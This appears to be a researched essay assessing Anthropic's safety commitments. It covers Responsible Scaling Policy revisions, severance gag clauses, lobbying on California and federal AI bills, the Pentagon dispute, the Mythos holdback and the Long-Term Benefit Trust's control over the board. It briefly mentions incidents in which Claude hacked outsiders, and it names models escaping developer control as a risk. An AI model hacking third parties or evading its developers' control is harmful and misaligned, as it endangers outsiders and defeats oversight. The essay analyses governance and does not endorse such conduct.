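Anthropic had also promised in 2023 to define the tests for each safety level before it trained models at the level below. Samin says Anthropic dropped this promise in October 2024 too. Anthropic acknowledged dropping it only in the March 2025 changelog, which presented the change as a new decision and gave the reason that dangerous capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. The website summary of the same revision mentions a new promise to review Anthropic's thresholds but omits the dropped one. When Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025,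 the LessWrong post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) accused Anthropic of releasing a model it classified as risky without meeting requirements it had promised to meet.

Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 protections about a week before releasing Opus 4, the first model to need them. The security standard concerns theft of a model's weights, the numerical settings that make up a trained model. It had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, but from 14 May 2025 it excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. According to Samin, Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop theft by an employee who had any access to the systems that process the weights.

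Anthropic argued in the changelog that the danger behind ASL-3 was large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick for bypassing the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. On its website, it called the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The argument is reasonable and Anthropic made it publicly, but it relaxed the standard days before first having to meet it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it had changed its mind about the danger or could not comply.

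Samin also reports, from people he does not name, that Anthropic's leaders regard the letter of the policy as irrelevant to their decisions. Ngo's objections to Samin's method have some force here. Ngo found it hard to distinguish what Samin had evidence for from what he inferred, and would have preferred fewer claims, each well supported. He suggested reading the post as a compilation of links and discarding most of the narrative. He added that people outside AI companies underestimate how easily a broadly trustworthy leader can let a few things slip. Another commenter answered that motives did not matter if Anthropic had made explicit statements and then violated them. Readers can at least compare the versions of the RSP themselves, without trusting Samin.

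### Version 3 and the end of the unilateral promise

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. The new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

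Anthropic attributed the change to a collective action problem. It argued that total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Amodei likewise believes that a pause is infeasible. In place of the old rule, Anthropic promised reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, a public list of safety goals and, in some cases, outside review.

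The new policy still contains promises to delay, and they depend on what competitors are doing:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
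| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of that kind | To delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Competitors are close behind or ahead, and at least one of them is careless | No promise to delay |

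In February, "highly capable" meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Since July, Anthropic has required either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of progress has doubled or soon will, plausibly because of automated research. It would not count the threshold as crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic's firm promises to delay therefore apply only around the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement.

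The last row of the table describes the race that most critics expect. If CA23 is right that Anthropic's lead would be less than a month, the first promise would seldom apply, and a single reckless competitor is enough to void the second. The old promise was valuable because it was supposed to hold even when competition made it hard to keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers believe Anthropic has broken its commitments, and that some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

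*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a defence of the new version posted on the EA Forum and LessWrong, argues that people should judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that change is bad: "It should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons". In the LessWrong discussion, the author says the hope was always for such commitments to lead to regulation, with escape clauses, and not for companies to pause voluntarily. GovAI's history partly supports this, finding that such policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the same discussion quotes earlier wording that readers could reasonably take as a promise: "if needed, we will delay AI deployment and/or development".

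Anthropic did at least publish this change and its reasons. A company that no longer intends to keep a promise should withdraw it before the time comes to keep it, and Anthropic did. That does not help anyone who took a job there, or defended the company in public, because of what it wrote in 2023.

Samin also cites a promise from March 2023, when Anthropic wrote that it would act as though AI might prove extremely hard to make safe until it had enough evidence otherwise, and that in the worst case its role would be to "sound the alarm". Samin contrasts this with Amodei's remark in July 2025 that he saw "absolutely no evidence" that the technology would be impossible to control. Amodei's call in November 2026 for legal limits on the pace of development is much closer to an alarm. But neither Amodei nor the RSP specifies what evidence would persuade the company that safe AI was impossible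 and that it should stop.

### Revisions and delays since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In April it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even if none of its conditions applied, which it described as a clarification. Later that month it gave the company's trustees a say in outside reviews. In May it changed the more serious of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons from models that could significantly help a capable team to models that could stand in for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says this tracks the real danger better, though the new threshold appears harder to reach. In July it stopped promising unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised them to at least 200 employees, saying some of the information was sensitive.

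In October, Anthropic committed to producing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

On 30 November, Amodei announced delays. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had pushed back the training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one frontier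 model while testing it further.

Amodei called the decision on training proactive, and no safety incident had prompted it. So Anthropic slowed down when, as far as outsiders can tell, its policy did not require it to. That counts against the prediction that version 3 would mean business as usual. But the slowdown is weak as a costly signal, because the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Anthropic can also end a voluntary pause whenever it wants. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic will itself try waiting 14 days.

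### What departing staff could say

All of these disputes rely on people inside the company being free to speak, and some former employees were not. Anthropic had offered severance agreements that barred them from disparaging the company and from revealing that the non-disparagement clause existed. Samin reports that at least one employee objected to these terms and that Anthropic refused to change them.

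OpenAI's similar agreements became public in May 2024, and OpenAI retreated from them. In July, Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, wrote that he knew of such agreements at Anthropic too. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied publicly that the company had recognized that routine use of these clauses conflicted with its mission and had recently been removing them from its standard agreements. He wrote that anyone who had signed one was "free to state that fact" and that the company regretted that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". He also said Anthropic would not enforce the clauses against people who raised safety concerns.

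Habryka called part of this a "straightforward lie", saying the agreements he had seen were not ambiguous at all. Neel Nanda, a former employee, then confirmed that his own had been "very explicit that I could not discuss the existence or terms of the agreement". By then, Anthropic had released him from it.

McCandlish's reply in July 2024 made a real concession by saying people were "free to state that fact," but it was wrong to describe the old contracts as "unclear" in the case of Nanda's and any others like it. McCandlish may not have known how they were worded, but a company apologizing for secrecy should have checked. Of the three cases, this is the clearest example of Anthropic publicly admitting a fault only after an outsider had exposed it, although McCandlish's account implies that work to remove the clauses had already begun.

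The remedy is now part of the RSP. Anthropic promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns, and not to bar anyone from disclosing that such a clause exists. It may still use such clauses for other subjects. Coxon and Zarkesh both publicly criticized the company within months of leaving in 2026, which is some evidence that the new rule works.

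## Lobbying on AI laws and the dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause, arguing that it does no good for one developer to hold back while the others race ahead. If that is right, only the law can slow them all, and how Anthropic acts when lawmakers try to do so matters more than its own policy.

### SB 1047

The first serious attempt was SB 1047, a bill state senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and guard against "critical harms" such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, created a state agency for frontier models and let the attorney general sue a careless developer before any harm occurred.

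In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. Its letter asked lawmakers to remove the new agency and limit the state's power to enforce the law before harm occurred. Under this proposal, the state would mostly have acted after a catastrophe, and a court would have considered the quality of the developer's safety plan when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted to narrow whistleblower protections and remove the requirement that cloud companies check who their largest customers were. It argued that the field was too young for officials to prescribe good practice.

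Lawmakers accepted much of this in August. They dropped the agency and largely limited fines to violations that had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop a violation. Lawmakers kept the checks on cloud customers. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

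Critics such as Samin hold that Anthropic weakened the bill. They say that suing a developer afterwards is little use if the harm is as large as Anthropic itself warns it could be, and that the company gave only hedged support after the legislature made concessions. Amodei's defenders answer that he improved the bill and came close to endorsing it, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.

Amodei gave his own account in a post on X in early December 2026, which 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, prints in translation. He thought the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was neutral towards it, and all of them detested it. He says he worked on it for hours a day over several weeks, drafting alternative versions himself and writing most of the July letter. He also tried to persuade the other companies and says he nearly succeeded,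 but they found even the amended bill too strict. He phoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's support. By his account, one investor made a mafia-style threat to get him to oppose the bill outright.

The veto supports part of this account, since a governor who rejected the weaker bill was unlikely to sign the stronger one. But the concessions weakened the bill and gained it little, because they did not win over the companies they were meant to persuade. Nobody can say whether an unqualified endorsement from Anthropic would have persuaded Newsom to sign.

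### The moratorium, SB 53 and the charge of regulatory capture

In 2025 Anthropic supported regulation more clearly. Republicans in Congress proposed barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. In June Amodei criticized the plan in *The New York Times* as "far too blunt an instrument" and called for a federal transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's milder successor to SB 1047, and Newsom signed it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.

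Some critics call SB 53 a diluted law and blame Anthropic for accepting it. Amodei replies that Anthropic had drafted a stronger proposal that influenced the bill, but its authors had to compromise to get a second large company to take a neutral position. He says SB 53 then made it possible to push tougher bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He also says Anthropic played a key part in Illinois's law, which he considers the strongest in the country.

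David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite complaint in October 2025, accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and of harming start-ups. Regulatory capture here means that a company shapes the rules to suit itself, for example by burdening smaller rivals. In November 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge, saying that alarming studies served people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence.

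The laws give that version little support. SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53 reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Start-ups bore almost none of the cost, which fell on Anthropic and its biggest competitors. Those competitors also do not act as if they were colluding with Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

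A subtler version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because SB 53 mostly turned into law what Anthropic already did, which made complying easier for Anthropic than for a rival without those practices. For the same reason, complying was no great sacrifice. Anthropic's support for the law did, however, bring it political hostility from the administration and from Leading the Future, a well-funded political group that fights AI regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026, and Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* that Amodei later added $1 million of his own.

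Anthropic itself has also argued that AI regulation could hurt start-ups. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark warned that New York's RAISE Act, a safety bill, could expose smaller companies to multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power, and Samin calls the warning false.

### The draft bill that leaked

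In June 2026 Anthropic went beyond calling for transparency and published the Advanced AI Framework, which proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block dangerous models. Amodei says that no other large AI company had backed such a power by then, and that nobody had pressed Anthropic to do so. A federal bill was already being drafted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes an early version by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who introduced the bill in July as the FRONTIER Act.

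On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine developers and their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), developers could pay their own evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result, and an evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

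Hashim (2026) made the fullest criticism in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Hashim grants that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act's rules on company security, escaped models and automated AI research. But evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. Because the draft would override state laws, tightening the rules would take a new act of Congress, even though Clark had recently said that full recursive self-improvement might arrive within a year.

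To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to officials or evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, objected to this omission. A judge hearing a case about imminent mass death would presumably consider that harm anyway.

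Anthropic's reputation suffered most from the draft's preemption provision, which would have overridden state laws on the same subject. The provision would have displaced SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, but not state laws on subjects such as child safety. Anthropic was therefore offering to trade away laws it had helped to pass. The draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, while the FRONTIER Act had no such bar. Calvin concluded that a dangerous model would probably be harder to stop under the bill than under existing law, and said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

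An Anthropic spokesperson first defended the text, saying it represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, then conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said Congress should override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft kept state liability law. He added that the thresholds came from California's statutes and that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. He compared the proposed court orders to those used for urgent workplace dangers.

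Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, used that comparison to argue the opposite. Workplace safety law lets an official obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, so the danger can be stopped before the dispute is heard. He thought AI law needed at least that much power, because some AI accidents cannot be undone. In practice, the government had already acted first with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, though in a "terrible ad hoc fashion". That experience probably partly explains Anthropic's draft. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government unable to enforce rules on everyone. That fear was reasonable after the year Anthropic had had, but the draft responded by weakening a power that the public might need.

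### Amodei's answer in December

In his December post, Amodei goes further than Cimino did. He takes responsibility for two mistakes: staff had presented the text as if it were a complete bill, and its preemption was too broad. He also says he had not read it, because nobody meant it as a serious push to pass a law. Congressional offices had asked to see the framework in legal language, and he had told his team to go ahead, to show that Anthropic meant what it said. He writes that if it had been a real campaign, he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington, as he had done for SB 1047 in California.

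Amodei had not looked at the text that Anthropic's lobbyists circulated, which makes it less likely that he personally planned to gut state law. But he now says the text was not even a first draft, which fits badly with the first statement, in which the spokesperson told Congress to act on the proposals. His sincerity and judgement can also reassure people only so far, since the lobbyists circulated a text that would have cancelled several states' safety laws without his having looked at it.

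He still defends the role of the courts. In his experience, an agency with unlimited discretion over releases need not reason carefully and may become lax, while one that must justify its decisions to a judge becomes rigorous. That is a fair argument for judicial review, but not for having the judge give no weight to the evaluators' findings.

Amodei's present position is much stronger than the draft. His November essay on pacing proposes that the law require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators embedded in each company, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the frontier. The December post explains that control over the pace would let safety findings delay or block a release, and that federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states may exceed. According to 凤凰网, he promised to be deeply involved in the coming months and to back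 or amend bills depending on how well they fit these principles. Outsiders will be able to check that promise against Anthropic's positions on particular bills. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, so Amodei's support may be tested on weaker bills than the one he describes.

### Nine charges and nine costly choices

After the leak, Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine items, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Four concern speed: a team designing Anthropic's own chips, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and Claude's "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. Two concern policy: the end of the unilateral pause promise, and a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on models used inside the company. The other three are things Anthropic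 said or circulated. It told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were caused by misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, a claim it later retracted. After a White House accord on superintelligence, it said that "you can't do safety from second place", and it also circulated the draft bill.

Amodei answered on 21 October. He described the four items about speed as ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier, and defended the two policy changes as necessary flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the last three better. Then he listed nine choices of his own that he said had made AI safer to Anthropic's disadvantage. Some guard against misuse (people doing harm with a model) and some against loss of control (a model acting against its developers' intentions).

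| Amodei's example | Danger it mainly addresses | Cost to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Backing SB 53 and other state laws | Both | Political hostility |
| Strict biological safeguards | Misuse | Rivals use the strictness as a selling point against it |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | Misuse | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate |
| Calling for mandatory testing | Both | Possible limits on its own releases |
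| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Misuse by a government | A contract and a federal ban |
| Supporting chip export controls | Misuse by authoritarian states | Small, since the controls also hinder competitors |
| Refusing companies controlled from China | Misuse by authoritarian states | Several hundred million dollars, by Amodei's estimate |
| Publishing detailed reports on its models | Both | Bad publicity when the findings are bad |
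| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | Neither directly | The stock |

The two lists hardly contradict each other, and a company could deserve both the credit and the criticism. Most of Amodei's examples show Anthropic limiting what customers and governments may do with its models. Most of Calvin's criticisms are about how fast Anthropic builds its next models and what it does with them internally, and the danger of losing control comes mainly from those activities. The November delays are a better answer to Calvin than anything Amodei cited in October.

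### Holding back Mythos

In February 2026, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them until June, when Anthropic had built stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that the company had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

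Four months without general sales of its best model is a long time for a company about to sell shares. The delay is still an imperfect costly signal, because releasing a powerful hacking tool without safeguards would have invited lawsuits and government intervention. A purely commercial firm might also have waited, though perhaps not as long. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's choices were expensive but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make them.

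The delay gave defenders time to repair their software. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits, so the head start was useful but short. The delay did not restrict Anthropic's own use of the models, and a company can speed up its research with a model it does not sell.

### China and the entente

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate. This cost Anthropic revenue, but it also served the company's interests, since Chinese developers had been training rival models on Claude's outputs, and it pleased China hawks in Washington. The policy is good evidence that Amodei means what he says about China, but it doesn't show that he is careful about AI.

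Amodei's view of China comes from a strategy he set out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under this "entente", a coalition of democracies secures a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by scaling up quickly, protecting its supply chain and denying its adversaries advanced chips and the machines that make them. The coalition then uses AI to gain military superiority and offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that support it. As more countries join, the remaining adversaries become better off accepting the same offer than continuing to compete. Export controls are central to the plan, and Amodei has defended them by comparing sales of advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

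Max Tegmark, who later signed the statement against Anthropic, replied on LessWrong that the strategy assumes someone can control the AI that wins the race. If nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control, the democracies gain nothing by building it first. Openly seeking military superiority also gives China strong reason to speed up and to distrust offers of cooperation.

Amodei's best reply is that a lead gives democracies room to slow down, which they could not do if China were level with them. That works only if they use the lead for caution, and in the 2024 essay he wrote of scaling quickly. His 2026 essays partly address this. In them he asks democratic governments to govern the pace of AI, and he now wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". These two aims are in tension, because China would raise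 the controls that preserve the lead as a grievance in the negotiations. They are still compatible, since rivals have signed arms agreements before while withholding technology from one another.

### The Pentagon's terms

The entente also explains why a company founded on caution sought military customers. In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Amazon and Palantir, a data company serving armies and intelligence services, to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and similar ones to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Critics objected that a company which warned of AI's dangers was helping to bring AI into warfare through a partner known for surveillance. They also argued that each side's military use of AI would push the other to hurry.

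Anthropic's terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Amodei until 27 February to agree. Officials threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, or to force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry.

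Amodei refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience accede". He supported other military uses, including planning and cyber operations, and did not rule out autonomous weapons in the future, but he thought current models were too unreliable for them. He also thought the law had not caught up with what AI could do with the data the government can already buy about its citizens.

President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the supply-chain label, a measure designed for use against foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures while the case went on, finding that they looked like punishment for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation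 made under another law.

Of the three choices, refusing the Pentagon is the strongest signal, because Anthropic knowingly risked a heavy penalty. The government had spelled out that penalty in advance, and it put far more than one contract at risk, since many of Anthropic's customers also do business with the Pentagon. A company that wanted only money or official favour could easily have complied. Public sympathy did send Claude to the top of Apple's chart of free apps, but Amodei could not have counted on that. The refusal suggests that Anthropic is willing to resist misuse by a powerful customer. But in the same week Anthropic published the policy that ended its unilateral promise to pause, so its firmness towards the Pentagon is a poor guide to how it would act if the danger came from its own research.

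Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use that Anthropic prohibited, and that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate within the law. Anthropic could answer that any supplier may decline a sale, and that the Pentagon accepted these limits when it signed. But the more the armed forces depend on a few frontier models, the more a supplier's refusal resembles a veto. If Amodei or a successor chose worse limits, people who approve of the current two would have no more say than the Pentagon did.

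## Who can overrule the founders: the Trust, the shareholders and outside raters

Whether anyone could stop Amodei, or a successor, from choosing badly depends first on who elects Anthropic's board. The company changed the election rules for its share sale. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, sets out the new rules. The company now has five classes of stock, two of which consist of a single share each.

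| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among them all | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of directors | No |
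| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

The general vote decides ordinary shareholder proposals and elects three of the seven directors. The Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects the other four. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) gives the same division, taken from the final prospectus in November, but adds that an appointment to one of the Trust's four seats needs an additional approval.

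The Class F share gives the founders control as a group. Unless a majority of them agree on how to vote it, its votes divide in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Dario and Daniela Amodei would therefore need two more founders to vote with them. New stock cannot dilute the share, and the founders keep it even if they give away nearly all their other stock (each has pledged to give away 80%). It lapses once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

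The Trust's share does not expire, so the Trust would become the strongest power in the company after the founders left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would then also split into three groups serving staggered three-year terms. This would stop a hostile buyer from replacing all the directors at once.

### If the Trust's directors wanted to remove Amodei

Boards normally dismiss a chief executive by simple majority, which means four votes on a board of seven. The Trust elects four directors, so if every seat was filled and all four agreed, they could dismiss Amodei over the other founders' objections. The founders' 50.1% would not let them block this, because it elects only the other three directors, and the power to remove the Trust's four generally belongs to the Trust.

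In practice the margin has been thinner. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong guide to the rules as of 7 October, lists only six directors. Three were the Amodei siblings and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The Trust's three were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis. The Trust's fourth director, Jay Kreps, had resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him.

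With that board, a vote to dismiss Amodei could have tied at three to three. The charter then in force let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest, which he clearly seems to have in a vote on his own job. But a motion fails if a tie isn't broken, so if he could still vote as a director, the empty seat protected him. A trust that takes its duty to supervise seriously should not leave its board majority incomplete for five months.

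A legal majority may also not be enough. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026). Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. The dismissal may not have been about safety. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) cites an independent review that blamed a breakdown of trust. Whatever the reason for a dismissal, Anthropic's staff could overturn a decision that no shareholder could, because they can take their skills to a rival. Some people who follow the company suggest that Amodei should tell employees now that he would not manoeuvre against the board or the Trust if either tried to remove him, and that they should not do so on his behalf. He would give up little by making this promise, and people would notice if he broke it.

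Dismissing the chief executive is also a blunt way to stop a dangerous model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They therefore influence a release mainly through the directors they pick. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on releases. By contrast, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general explicitly authorizes the safety committee of its non-profit parent to halt a release, even if the model passes the company's own safety thresholds. Altman or someone he designates makes the ordinary release decisions.

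### If founders and employees wanted to end the Trust

The older worry was that investors could get rid of the Trust. In *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a site tracking the conduct of AI companies, pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, on terms Anthropic had not published. He argued that the company had never shown the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

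Later disclosures answered part of this. A timetable showed the Trust's share of the board rising from one director in five to three in five by November 2024, which satisfied him that the Trust would really get its majority. Stein-Perlman's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* then quoted the thresholds for changing the charter's provisions on the Trust. There were two routes:

- the holders of 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the Series A preferred stock (from an early funding round) and 75% of the other voting preferred stock, all agreeing; or
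- the holders of 85% of all voting power, not counting the Trust's own.

Those requirements are hard to meet, and it later became public that Amazon and Google, the two largest outside investors, held no voting shares and so could not help meet them. Stein-Perlman had also suspected a loophole in a clause letting the company and long-standing stockholders enforce the trust agreement. Someone independent told him that the clause was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the Trust broke its own rules. He was relieved, although he had not verified this.

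The share sale replaced this arrangement with one that matters more to whether the founders should be trusted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The founders now need the support of their own employees, who vote through the Class E shares, instead of the investors they needed under the first of the old routes. This reduces the danger Stein-Perlman described but increases another, because the founders, whom the Trust is supposed to restrain, are one of the two groups that can together remove it.

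How well the employees protect the Trust depends on the majority required of them and on what they want. They have reasons to go along with the founders, who hired them, and unlike the trustees they often own shares. But Hubinger and Marks showed in September that senior staff will contradict the company's public tone, and at least one employee has listed abolition of the Trust "without a good replacement" among the things that would make them quit. A founder trying to abolish the Trust during a dispute over safety would be asking people like these for their votes. That seems a real obstacle, though a much weaker one if the dispute were about something that threatened everyone's stock.

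The trust agreement and a voting agreement to which the Trust appears to be a party would settle much of this, but Anthropic had published neither by 7 October. loops thought the voting agreement might oblige the Trust to choose directors in certain ways, and that the trust agreement presumably let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the Trust. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, still described a trust with enormous influence and undisclosed terms. Anthropic should not have kept those terms secret for three years while asking the public to rely on the Trust as a safeguard.

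### The trustees and the people they choose

The sale did reveal how the Trust chooses its members. Existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must first notify the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei. Nasdaq's rules exempt Anthropic from having a fully independent nominating committee because the Trust controls the board. The notice gives Amodei, the company's president, early warning of who will oversee her and her brother, though it does not give her a veto. The founders also helped to pick the first trustees. Frazier called the whole arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

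The four trustees are distinguished. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and once advised Senator John McCain. Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on national security. Kahn (2026) reported his appointment in October in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. A fifth seat is empty.

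According to the prospectus, the trustees are meant to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields. None of these four made a career in AI safety, and neither did the three directors they had in place in October. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

That complaint is fair but not decisive. Someone who has run a central bank knows how to make an unpopular decision under pressure, and the head of a drug company is used to holding back a product until trials finish. But they may not be able to tell when a reassuring technical report is wrong. Unless they have their own technical staff, as outside critics have urged, they will rely on the managers they supervise for that judgment. The board approved the RSP that ended the unilateral promise to pause, so the Trust's directors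 at least did not prevent it. Outsiders can't tell whether those directors were persuaded or merely deferred.

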